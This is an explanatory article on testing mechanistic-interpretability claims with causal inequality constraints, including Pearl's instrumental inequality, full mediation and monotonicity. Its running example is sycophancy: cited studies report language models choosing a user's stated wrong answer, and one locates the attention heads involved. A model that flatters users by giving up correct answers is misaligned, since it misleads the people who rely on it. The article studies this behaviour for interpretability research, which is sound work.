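# Can inequality constraints refute claims about hidden mechanisms in neural networks?

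## What does it mean to say that a hidden feature mediates a behaviour, and what would refute it?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, whose details are learned from training data rather than written by a programmer. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The numbers a network computes between its input and output are its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through these activations. They use "feature" for a pattern of activation that tracks something a person can name, such as whether the text is in French, and "circuit" for a group of components that work together on a task.

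Many of the field's findings claim that a change to the input alters the model's behaviour through a particular feature or circuit. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists have worked for decades on how to test such causal claims when they cannot measure every relevant variable. They have shown that a causal hypothesis can imply limits on the observed data even when some of its variables are unobserved. If the data violate a limit, some part of the hypothesis is wrong. To apply this test to a neural network, we must first state the claim about the feature precisely enough to derive limits from it.

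### A network as a causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network as three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. A list like this, with one equation per variable and the variable's causes on the right-hand side, is a structural causal model. Nothing inside it is random. Once X has a value, everything else follows, and chance comes in only through the choice of input. (A chatbot's replies do vary from one attempt to the next, because the software usually draws each word at random from probabilities that the network outputs. The prompt still settles those probabilities.)

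A doctor or an economist has to guess at the causal graph, the diagram of what affects what, but a neural network's can be read directly. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network's computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output. That graph is far too large to explain anything, so researchers propose a much smaller one, with a handful of nodes, to explain how the model does one particular thing. Unlike the full graph, the smaller one can be wrong.

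Researchers test whether a hidden feature mediates a behaviour by intervening on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention as replacing the representation at some layer with a chosen value while the rest of the computation stays intact. This is written do(M=m), where M is the representation and m is the chosen value, and it differs from observing that M equals m. Suppose an activation predicts very well whether a model will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, but Joshi and colleagues note that earlier layers may instead encode some other concept that affects both. In that case, forcing the activation to a new value might have no effect on the refusal.

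### A prompt with and without the user's opinion

Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions both with and without an opening line such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. With that line, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

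This will be the running example. The cue, Z, is the line with the user's opinion. The experimenter flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether to include the line (Z = 1) or leave it out (Z = 0). The mediator, M, is a "user's view" feature somewhere inside the model that is either on (M = 1) or off (M = 0). The behaviour, Y, is agreement, with Y = 1 if the model picks the user's answer and Y = 0 if not. For prompts without the line, the experimenter decides beforehand which answer the user would have given, so that Y is defined for them too.

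The on/off switch is a simplification. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the opinion to a set of early attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Those heads output a vector of real numbers, which is not limited to two states.

One more variable, U, is an unmeasured confounder, or hidden common cause. It stands for anything else that influences both the feature and the answer, such as the rest of the prompt or other activations in the network. For example, a question on an obscure topic might turn the feature on and also make the model more likely to accept whatever answer someone suggests.

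The hypothesis is now a small graph with arrows from Z to M, from M to Y, and from U to both M and Y. The missing arrows matter most. There is no arrow between U and Z, because the coin flip does not depend on anything in the prompt. There is also no arrow directly from Z to Y, which represents the claim under test that the opinion affects the answer only through the feature.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and full mediation

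For a given prompt, M(z) is the value the feature takes when the cue Z is z, and Y(z, m) is the answer when the cue is z and the experimenter sets the feature to m. A direct effect is an effect of Z on Y that does not pass through M, and an indirect effect is one that does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that "direct" can mean two things here. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives them a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect when aspirin is held at its usual level without treatment, which is zero, so the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when aspirin is held at a level the researcher picks, and if that level is above zero, the drug works.

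A prompt can behave like this patient. Suppose the feature turns on only when the user gives an opinion, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. Suppose also that the model agrees only when the opinion and the feature are both present, so Y(1, 1) = 1 and the other three values of Y are 0.

| Effect | Definition | Value for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
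| Natural indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Controlled direct, feature off | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Controlled direct, feature on | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 1 |

Adding the opinion flips the answer, yet both natural effects are zero, because the flip requires both the opinion and the feature, and each natural effect changes only one of them. With the feature held on, adding the opinion still changes the answer, so the opinion must also reach the output some other way. A researcher who looked only at the natural direct effect would find zero and might wrongly conclude that the opinion acts entirely through the feature.

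For this reason full mediation needs a strict definition, which is that Y(0, m) = Y(1, m) for every value m and every prompt. Once the feature has its value, the opinion makes no further difference. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, call this the "sharp null of full mediation" and develop tests of it for economics. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) gives an averaged version, in which only the mean outcome has to depend on the mediator alone, so the average direct effects are zero. The average direct effect can be zero even when the strict claim is false for every prompt, for example if the opinion directly pushes the model towards agreement on half the prompts and equally away from it on the other half.

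Researchers usually look for a mediator by activation patching. As Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, describe it, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces the output of one component with the output that the component had on another prompt, and records how the result changes. Chen and colleagues took activations from a run without the opinion and put them, one component at a time, into a run with it. They scored the result by logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each candidate for the next piece of text. Suppose the right answer leads the user's answer by 2 points in the plain run and trails it by 3 in the run with the opinion, and that after the patch it leads by 0.5. The patch has won back 3.5 of the 5 points, a recovery of 0.7. Zero would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it brought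 back the plain run's preference in full. In the notation above, patching measures Y(1, M(0)), and under full mediation this has to equal the plain run's Y(0, M(0)). (The awkward prompt in the table would pass that check as well.)

### Claims that data could contradict

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued early on that interpretability had too few such hypotheses and relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after they reset all of the network's parameters to new starting values, so the maps could hardly be showing what the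 network had learned.

Leavitt and Morcos also strengthened one hypothesis step by step. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". No experiment could contradict it, because nobody can say what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation. A better version predicts that switching such neurons off will lower the network's accuracy. The best version predicts that accuracy will fall in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and specifies what should happen instead if a rival hypothesis is true.

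Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, repeat the demand six years on that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think causal methods come closer to this than the older pictures did, but complain that several features can appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose among them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten interpretability papers and found no falsifiability test in any of them, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. They picked the papers by hand and one person did the coding, so the review illustrates the gap but can't measure how common it is.

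By this standard, "the user's-view feature matters for sycophancy" is a poor hypothesis. "The feature carries part of the effect" is not much better here, because it allows a direct effect of any size. "The opinion affects agreement only through this feature" is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct effect.

A claim of mediation can imply either an equality or an inequality that the data must satisfy. For example, a concert hall might have a turnstile at the front door, and the hypothesis might be that nobody gets in any other way. If the staff also count everyone who leaves, the number of people inside must equal entries minus exits. With 400 entries and 70 exits, there must be exactly 330 people in the hall, and a headcount of 331 would violate this equality constraint. If nobody counts the exits, the hypothesis implies only that the headcount can't be more than 400. This inequality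 constraint is weaker, but a headcount of 430 would still mean that people had got in another way.

If no hidden common cause U affected both the feature and the model's agreement, full mediation would imply that, among prompts with the feature on, the model agrees equally often with and without the user's opinion. With U, that equality can fail even though full mediation is true. Suppose there are 300 prompts of three sorts, 100 of each. In the first sort, the feature is always on, and the model agrees whenever it is on. In the second, the feature comes on only with the opinion, and the model agrees whenever it is on. In the third, the feature also comes on only with the opinion, but the model never agrees. The opinion has no direct effect on agreement in any of these prompts. Without the opinion, the feature is on in 100 prompts, and the model agrees in all 100. With the opinion, the feature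 is on in all 300, and the model agrees in 200. The rate of agreement with the feature on therefore drops from 100% to 67%, and anyone who relied on the equality would reject a true hypothesis.

*Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2012) observes that a causal model can be tested only if it constrains the data. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) explains that models with hidden variables can imply both equalities and inequalities, and that data which contradict either kind falsify the model. The best-known inequalities are the instrumental inequalities that Pearl published in 1995. For the graph with Z, M, Y and U, inequalities are the only constraints to test when the measured variables take finitely many values, but they still make the model testable.

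### Why a failed test counts for more than a passed one

If the data violate the limit, then full mediation, or something else used to derive the limit, is false. But data that respect the limit do not show that full mediation holds. Suppose every prompt to a model behaves like the one in the table. Without the opinion, the feature is always off and the model never agrees. With the opinion, the feature is always on and the model always agrees. Full mediation is false for this model, but a fully mediated effect could produce exactly the same data, so the data satisfy every constraint that full mediation puts on them.

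Kwon and Roth give an example from real data. An earlier study had found that cognitive behavioural therapy for new mothers improved their economic outcomes, and the researchers suggested two routes, a grandmother's presence in the home and a better relationship with the husband. Kwon and Roth's tests rejected each route alone as the whole explanation, but did not reject the two together. They caution that other routes may still exist.

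A violated limit can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has testable consequences only when combined with background assumptions, so when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be false instead of the hypothesis. Too many people in the concert hall could mean that there is a second door or that the turnstile is faulty. In the sycophancy example, the assumptions include a fair coin and enough prompts to rule out chance, both of which an experimenter can arrange. Some tests also assume monotonicity, which means that the opinion doesn't turn the feature off for any prompt.

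Researchers can be less sure that they have measured M correctly. If they count the feature as "on" above some threshold, but the answer also depends on how far above the threshold it is, then the opinion can act entirely through the feature and still appear to bypass it. A refutation in that case counts against mediation by the feature as measured, and someone who believes in the mechanism can reasonably ask for a better measurement before abandoning the claim.

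## If every activation can be read and set, why would anyone need inequalities?

Statisticians developed these inequalities to study people, and nobody can see how the same person would have fared under a different treatment. But nothing inside a neural network is random, as Asiaee noted, so an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the user's opinion and read the feature both times. With that much access, checking directly seems better than relying on limits on probabilities.

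### What a pair of runs can show

Full mediation has to hold for every prompt, so one counterexample refutes it, without a coin flip or a large sample. Suppose that on one prompt the feature is on in both runs, but the model picks the user's answer only when the prompt includes the opinion. Then Y(0, 1) = 0 and Y(1, 1) = 1, which full mediation rules out. The rest of the prompt was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. Other activations may have differed, but only because of the opinion, so they are part of a direct effect.

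If the opinion turns the feature on, the pair alone can't separate their effects, because both changed together. But the experimenter can also set the feature. For an on/off feature, four runs per prompt give Y(0, 0), Y(0, 1), Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1), which are all the values the definition uses. The prompt from the last section where both natural effects were zero fails this check.

Inequalities can't improve on running each prompt with and without the opinion. When data violate Pearl's instrumental inequality, the pooled frequencies imply that for at least one prompt, the answer changes but the feature doesn't. Paired runs can identify such prompts directly, sometimes even when the inequality holds. Suppose the feature is always on in 1,000 prompts. In 50 of them the model agrees only when the opinion is included, in another 50 only when it is left out, and in the rest never. The agreement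 rate is 5% either way, so the inequality holds, even though the paired runs contain 100 counterexamples.

Economists rarely have this option. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known 1991 study that used people's quarter of birth to estimate how education affects wages. Quarter of birth plays the role of the cue and is assumed to affect wages only through education. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and it amounts to full mediation. Each person has only one birthday and one education, so economists have no second run to compare.

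Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about networks, arguing that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too strong for a particular edit to an open model, since the experimenter can make the edit and observe the result. Their worry is stronger for claims about concepts, because running an edit shows what happens when certain numbers change, but not that the change amounts to removing "the user's view".

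Paired runs also cover only the prompts somebody tries. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal in the test set, although only one affects the output. A simplified explanation that names the wrong input can pass its intervention tests but fail when the inputs differ.

### How a summary brings hidden variables back

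So far M has been a switch that the experimenter can read without error. In practice, "the user's-view feature is on" summarises many activations, and different patterns of activation can get the same label. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) work out how this affects a causal graph in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*.

Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. A customer's insurance company affects which plan the customer has, and the plan alone determines the chance that the company approves a claim.

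| Plan | Chance of approval | Share of Company A's customers | Share of Company B's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cheap) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 (cheap) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 (expensive) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now suppose a data scientist records only whether each plan is cheap or expensive. Among Company A's customers with cheap plans, 80% have plan 1 and 20% have plan 2, so the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For Company B the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The company has no direct effect on approval, but it seems to have one because the label "cheap" doesn't distinguish plan 1 from plan 2, and knowing the company helps predict which of the two a customer has.

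Xia and Bareinboim turn this into a rule that the summarised graph needs an extra arrow from the cause straight to the outcome if a summary of the mediator merges states that have different effects. They tested the rule on images of coloured digits, where the digit affects the image and the image determines a colour label. They reduced each image to "light" or "dark" and trained generative models to estimate the effect of shade on the label for each digit. As they added data, the error of the model with the extra arrow kept falling, but the model without it never learned the right answer.

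The same thing can happen within a single pair of runs. Suppose the feature counts as on if either of two components, R and S, is active. Only R is active when the opinion is absent and only S when it is present, and the model agrees only when S is active. The summary is "on" in both runs, but the answer changes, so the pair refutes full mediation by the summary even though the opinion acts entirely through R and S.

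A summary can also create a hidden common cause. Suppose early activations track three levels of how obscure a question is, and a researcher merges the upper two into "obscure". The highest level turns the feature on and also makes the model agree, the middle level does neither, and the feature has no effect on the answer. Among the prompts labelled "obscure", the feature and agreement then always occur together. The lost distinction between levels is a hidden common cause of M and Y, even though the researcher could have read every activation. Xia and Bareinboim have a rule for this case too, and *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2023) shows that combining variables can remove confounding as well as create it. This problem can arise in pooled data but not in paired runs, because the question is equally obscure in both runs of a pair.

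None of this happens if any two states with the same label have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition, and note that researchers usually assume it and can seldom verify it. In a network, researchers could at least look for violations by setting different activation patterns that share a label and comparing the outputs.

### What counts as setting a summary

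If "on" covers many patterns of activation, do(M = 1) is ambiguous as well. In the insurance example, giving everyone plan 1 and giving everyone plan 2 both count as giving everyone a cheap plan, but the approval rate is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2. Xia and Bareinboim resolve the ambiguity by defining setting the plan to "cheap" as drawing plan 1 or 2 in the proportions usual for that customer's company. If 70% of customers are with Company A, the overall approval rate is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596.

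Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask when a model of such summaries predicts interventions correctly. They separate actions, which someone carries out in the world, from interventions, which exist only in the model. The model makes a testable prediction only once someone specifies which actions count as which interventions. They prove that if an action counts as do(M = 1) exactly when its results match the model's prediction for do(M = 1), no experiment could refute any model that fits the ordinary data.

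In one example, six spots are numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd-numbered spots give a reward and even-numbered spots give a penalty. Someone who picks spots at random gets the reward two times in three on the left and one time in three on the right, so a simple model predicts that going left gives a reward with probability 2/3. This is correct if "going left" means picking one of the three left-hand spots at random. If it means walking to the nearest one, spot 2, the person always gets the penalty.

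The problem remains even when the relationships are linear. In another of their examples, a heart-disease score equals twice a person's LDL cholesterol minus their HDL cholesterol, plus noise. A model fitted to total cholesterol predicts that one extra unit raises the score by 0.5, but the score rises by 2 if the extra unit is LDL and falls by 1 if it is HDL. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with two averages where even the direction of causation depends on which components someone can change.

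In the sycophancy example, an experimenter should therefore decide in advance which edits count as turning the feature on. Copying the feature's state from a randomly chosen prompt where it came on naturally is like picking a random spot on the left. Adding the same fixed vector every time is more like always walking to spot 2. The two edits could produce different results for the same feature even though neither is a mistake.

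### When the pairs or the interventions are missing

Paired runs are the better test when an experimenter has them and trusts the measurement of M. In at least six situations, one or both of these conditions fail.

| Situation | Same prompt with and without the cue? | Can M be read? | Can M be set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs without shared seeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled logs | No | Yes | No |
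| Cue applied during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feature not yet located | Yes | No | No |
| Closed model | Yes | No | No |
| Intervention that may be unnatural | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

The answers in the table determine which inequality could apply. Without pairs, an experimenter who can read M still has P(M, Y | Z), the frequency of each combination of feature and answer with and without the cue. Pearl's instrumental inequality limits these frequencies. If the experimenter can also set M, then P(Y | do(M=m)) is available too and adds further limits. If nobody can read M, only the answers Y remain, and they can count against a mediator only if the hypothesis restricts it, for example to two states.

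Random outputs matter most when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. An unlucky word early on might turn the feature on and also push the model towards the user's answer, so the random draws become a hidden common cause even for one fixed prompt. A seed is a number that determines those draws. If the two runs don't share one, a changed answer may be down to chance. By repeating the prompt many times, the experimenter can still estimate P(M, Y | Z) for that prompt alone. (If the model answers immediately and the feature comes on before any word is drawn, the experimenter can compare the output probabilities directly and doesn't need an inequality.)

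Pooled logs might come from a company that added the cue to a random half of its users' conversations and, for privacy, kept only counts of cue, feature and answer. Each conversation happened once, and nobody can rerun it without the text. The counts give only P(M, Y | Z). The random assignment is essential because if users chose whether to give an opinion, those who did and those who didn't probably asked different questions, and U then influences Z as well.

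A cue can also come during training. Suppose a lab trains twenty models and gives ten of them, chosen at random, extra documents in which assistants defer to users. No single model has both histories. The lab could train a twin for each model from the same starting point, but it would have to find the same feature again in the twin, which has different parameters. Without twins, the lab can still set the feature in each model and measure P(M, Y | Z) across models, though twenty is a small sample. Training cues, like summaries, are also ambiguous. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a developer could try to make a model more honest through several training methods, and that people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

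Sometimes researchers suspect that a feature exists but haven't found it, for example a single on/off state behind both agreement with the user and flattery. They can run every prompt with and without the user's opinion and record both behaviours, but they can't measure M. Outsiders who study a closed model are in much the same position, since they can send prompts and see replies but not activations. If the model shows its written reasoning, they can take M to be whether the reasoning mentions the user's opinion, and measure P(M, Y | Z). This tests a claim about the text, not about a feature inside the network.

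Finally, an experimenter may be able to set the feature but doubt the result. Copying the feature's state from a chemistry question into a history question could produce a combination of activations that neither prompt would produce, and the model's answer may reflect that odd combination more than the feature. The readings from untouched runs are still valid, so a prompt with an unchanged feature and a changed answer still counts against full mediation. If the experimenter has no pairs either, only P(M, Y | Z) from untouched runs remains. But if the feature is off in every prompt without the opinion and on in every prompt with it, no untouched pair has an unchanged feature. Then neither the pairs nor the instrumental inequality can refute the claim, and only an intervention the experimenter trusts could.

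## Which inequalities follow if a cue acts only through one measured feature?

Suppose researchers find that the user's opinion turns the feature on, and that turning the feature on makes the model agree. These findings don't show that any of the opinion's effect passes through the feature, because they may be true of different prompts.

Suppose that in 50 of 100 prompts, the opinion turns the feature on and makes the model agree, but the answer doesn't depend on the feature. In the other 50, the feature stays off with or without the opinion, and the model agrees only if an experimenter switches the feature on. Both findings hold on average, since the opinion turns the feature on in half the prompts and the feature can produce agreement in the other half. The opinion also raises agreement by 50 percentage points, but none of that effect passes through the feature.

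Political scientists often rely on even less evidence. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading journals and found that 161 tested a causal mechanism. About 40% of those tested it by showing that the treatment changed the proposed mediator, and only 16 papers used formal mediation analysis. In one experiment that Blackwell and colleagues re-examined, students in Chile toured a museum about Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. The tour increased both support for democratic institutions (by 15 points, with each measure split into high and low) and negative emotions (by 46 points), and the original researchers suggested that emotion was part of the mechanism. Blackwell and colleagues found that the data were compatible with indirect effects from −22 to +80 points. The range still included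 zero when they assumed that the tour never reduced anyone's negative emotions. They proved that the range always includes zero under this kind of assumption, even if researchers also assume that the mediator raises the outcome on average.

Mediation can also occur when the average effect on the mediator is zero. Suppose the opinion turns the feature on in 30% of prompts and off in another 30%, so its average effect on the feature is zero. If the feature causes agreement in the first 30% and prevents it in the other 30%, the opinion still produces agreement in 60% of prompts through the feature.

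The pooled frequencies P(M, Y | Z) can sometimes show that part of the cue's effect bypasses a feature, but they generally can't show that any of the effect passes through it.

### Pearl's instrumental inequality

Under full mediation, if a prompt's feature is off both with and without the opinion, the model must give the same answer both times. No prompt can therefore belong to both of these groups:

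- prompts where, without the opinion, the feature is off and the model disagrees;
- prompts where, with the opinion, the feature is off and the model agrees.

If two groups of prompts have no members in common, their shares can't add up to more than 100%. Because a coin flip decides which prompts get the opinion, the experimenter can measure one group's share on the prompts without it and the other's on the prompts with it, without using any prompt twice.

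*On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl 2013, first published in 1995) extends this to cues, mediators and outcomes with any finite number of values. For every value m of the mediator,

Σ_y max_z P(m, y | z) ≤ 1.

For a given value of the mediator, each possible answer has a cue setting under which that value and answer occur together most often. These highest frequencies, one per answer, can't add up to more than 1.

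The proof takes four lines.

1. If the hypothesis is true, P(m, y | z) = Σ_u P(u) P(m | z, u) P(y | m, u). The first factor is P(u) and not P(u | z), because the coin flip makes Z independent of U. The last is P(y | m, u) and not P(y | m, z, u), because the cue makes no further difference once M has its value.
2. Fix m. For each answer y, let z_y be the cue setting that makes P(m, y | z) largest.
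3. Add up over the answers: Σ_y P(m, y | z_y) = Σ_u P(u) Σ_y P(m | z_y, u) P(y | m, u).
4. P(m | z_y, u) is a probability, so it is at most 1. Replacing it with 1 can only increase the right-hand side, which becomes Σ_u P(u) Σ_y P(y | m, u). For each u the probabilities of the different answers sum to 1, so the total is Σ_u P(u) = 1.

The proof holds however many values U has and however strongly U affects the feature and the answer. If the cue also affected the answer directly, the last factor in line 3 would be P(y | m, z_y, u). The sum over y would then combine probabilities from different cue settings, which can add up to more than 1. The proof also fails if Z depends on U, because P(u) would then change with z.

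Pearl was writing about instrumental variables, which economists and medical researchers use to estimate the effect of one thing on another when hidden common causes influence both. In a drug trial where some patients don't take what the doctor prescribes, the random assignment is the instrument, and researchers assume that it affects recovery only through the drug. If a carefully randomised trial violates the inequality, the assignment must have affected patients in some other way, for example because they disliked the idea of being treated. The inequality can therefore test an assumption that many economists had thought untestable. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist had said in 1994 that it couldn't be tested even with a randomised instrument.

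### Table A: a violation without further assumptions

Here are some invented frequencies for the sycophancy example.

| Table A | Off, disagrees | Off, agrees | On, disagrees | On, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the opinion | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the opinion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With the feature off, the highest frequency of disagreement is P(M=0, Y=0 | Z=0) = 0.7 and the highest frequency of agreement is P(M=0, Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.5. These add up to 1.2, so the data violate the inequality.

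The excess also gives a minimum size for the direct effect. By inclusion–exclusion, the share of prompts in both of any two groups is at least the sum of the groups' shares minus 1, which here is 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2. So in at least 20% of prompts, the feature is off both times but the answer changes from disagreement to agreement. The experimenter can't tell which prompts these are.

Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, show that one can also infer the direction of the average direct effect from such a violation. Suppose an experimenter held the feature off in every prompt. With the opinion, the model would agree in at least 50% of prompts, because in 50% the feature is already off and the model agrees. Without the opinion, it would agree in at most 30%, because in 70% the feature is already off and the model disagrees. Adding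 the opinion would therefore raise agreement by at least 20 points and, by the same reasoning, at most 80. This increase is the average controlled direct effect with the feature off. Their paper is about checking instruments, but they end by noting that these effects are "important for explaining causal mechanisms", anticipating Kwon and Roth's later use of such tests.

A well-known case outside AI has the same structure. A 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley looked for a direct effect of applicants' sex by comparing men and women who had applied to the same department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that this comparison assumes no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision, though an applicant's academic background could easily do so. The paper drops that assumption and uses the instrumental inequalities to test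 whether sex affects admission only through the choice of department.

### When a direct effect goes undetected

With two values each for Z, M and Y, the rule gives four inequalities, one for each combination of feature state and direction of change in the answer. In table A the four sums are 1.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The sums total 2 in any such table, so at most one of them can exceed 1. If data satisfy all four inequalities, some model with full mediation and a suitable U would produce exactly those data. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) notes that no stronger test exists for this case, and that variables with more values need a more general test, which Bonet published in 2001.

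The inequality can hold even when the cue has large direct effects on the answer. It can fail only if the feature's rates imply that, for some prompts, the feature is in the same state with and without the opinion. In table A, the feature is off in 80% of prompts without the opinion and 60% with it, so it must be off both times in at least 40%. If it were off in 80% without the opinion and 20% with it, the opinion could change the feature in every prompt, and no pattern of answers would violate the inequality. A feature that responds strongly to the cue is therefore harder to rule out as the only mediator.

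Pooling different kinds of prompt can also hide a violation. Full mediation must hold for every prompt, so history questions and chemistry questions must each satisfy the inequality. If the sum is 1.2 for history and 0.6 for chemistry, with equal numbers of each, the pooled sum is 0.9, which satisfies the inequality. Wang, Robins and Richardson therefore test subgroups. They used data on 3,010 men to ask whether growing up near a college affects earnings only through education. When they grouped the men by work experience alone, the data violated the inequalities (p = 0.01, where p is the probability of a violation at least this large if the hypothesis were true). When they also grouped by race and region, they found no significant violation. Nobody randomises where people grow up, so the violation might come from a direct effect of living near a college or from something else that differs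 between places, such as motivation. If a coin flip decides which prompts get the cue, the second explanation is ruled out.

### What monotonicity adds

The inequalities become much stricter under monotonicity. If the opinion never turns the feature off, any prompt whose feature is off with the opinion must also have it off without the opinion. Under full mediation, the model then gives the same answer both times. So every prompt in the "off, agrees" group with the opinion is also in that group without it, and the same is true of "off, disagrees". For each answer y,

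P(M=0, Y=y | Z=0) ≥ P(M=0, Y=y | Z=1).

The mirror image holds for prompts whose feature is on without the opinion. It must stay on, and the answer can't change, so

P(M=1, Y=y | Z=1) ≥ P(M=1, Y=y | Z=0).

*Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) derives limits like these more generally, by listing the groups each prompt could end up in when the opinion is added. A prompt that is "off, agrees" without the opinion can stay there or move to either "on" group, but can't move to "off, disagrees". A prompt that is "on, agrees" has to stay there. Artstein's theorem turns these permitted moves into sharp inequalities between the group frequencies with and without the opinion.

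Table B shows how much difference the assumption makes.

| Table B | Off, disagrees | Off, agrees | On, disagrees | On, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the opinion | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With the opinion | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The largest of the four instrumental sums is 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, well below the limit of 1. But when the opinion is added, the share of prompts with the feature off and the model agreeing rises from 0.10 to 0.18, which can't happen under monotonicity and full mediation. If monotonicity holds, the increase of 0.08 must come from prompts where the feature stays off and the opinion changes the answer directly. The feature is off in 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40 of prompts with the opinion, and under monotonicity it is also off in these prompts without the opinion. So the opinion directly affects at least 0.08/0.40 = 20% of these prompts.

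The totals alone cast doubt on full mediation. The feature is on in 40% of prompts without the opinion and 60% with it, so the opinion turns it on in 20%. If the opinion acted only through the feature, only the answers to those prompts could change, yet agreement rises by 28 points, from 40% to 68%.

The test depends on monotonicity, which here means that the opinion never turns the feature off. Economists call cases that violate this assumption "defiers", and if 8% of prompts were defiers, that would be enough to explain table B without any direct effect. Suppose the opinion turns the feature off in 8% of prompts, where the model agrees whether the feature is on or off, and turns it on in 28%, where the model agrees only when the feature is on. If the feature and answer stay the same in all the other prompts, a suitable mix of them reproduces table B exactly. Using the monotone test therefore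 requires a reason to think that fewer than 8% of prompts are defiers.

Researchers can partly check monotonicity from pooled data. Blackwell and colleagues suggest estimating the effect on the mediator separately for different subgroups, because monotonicity rules out a negative average effect in any of them. They did this for an experiment in which reading a story about a transgender person or an undocumented immigrant reduced prejudice. For each of the four proposed mediators, including empathy, the estimated effect was negative for a noticeable share of participants. In the sycophancy example, the opinion might turn the feature on more often overall but less often for medical questions. But this check can't find defiers that are outnumbered within every subgroup.

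### Mediators with several values or several parts

A feature might have three levels instead of two, or a claim might name several features together. Kwon and Roth derive inequalities for both cases. Let k be one value of the mediator and A any set of answers. Under full mediation,

Let Z be 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. If the cue affects the output Y only through the measured feature M, then for any set of outputs A and any feature value k, P(Y in A, M=k | Z=1) − P(Y in A, M=k | Z=0) is at most the share of prompts that the cue moves to k from another value.

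The left-hand side is how much more often the mediator has value k and the answer is in A when the cue is present. Only prompts whose mediator changes to k when the cue is added can contribute to this increase, because prompts whose mediator is k with or without the cue give the same answer both times. If the feature is on/off and monotonicity holds, no prompt moves from on to off, so for "off" the right-hand side is zero and the formula gives the inequality that table B violates.

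If the feature has more than two values, the data may not determine how many prompts the cue moves to a given value. Kwon and Roth illustrate this with a three-level mediator. For a feature, the levels could be "off", "weak" and "strong".

| | Off | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| With the cue | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The cue might move 20% of prompts from off to strong and none to weak, or it might move 20% from off to weak and a different 20% from weak to strong. Both patterns are monotone and fit the table equally well. The hypothesis is not refuted if at least one such pattern satisfies the inequality for every level at once, which a computer can check.

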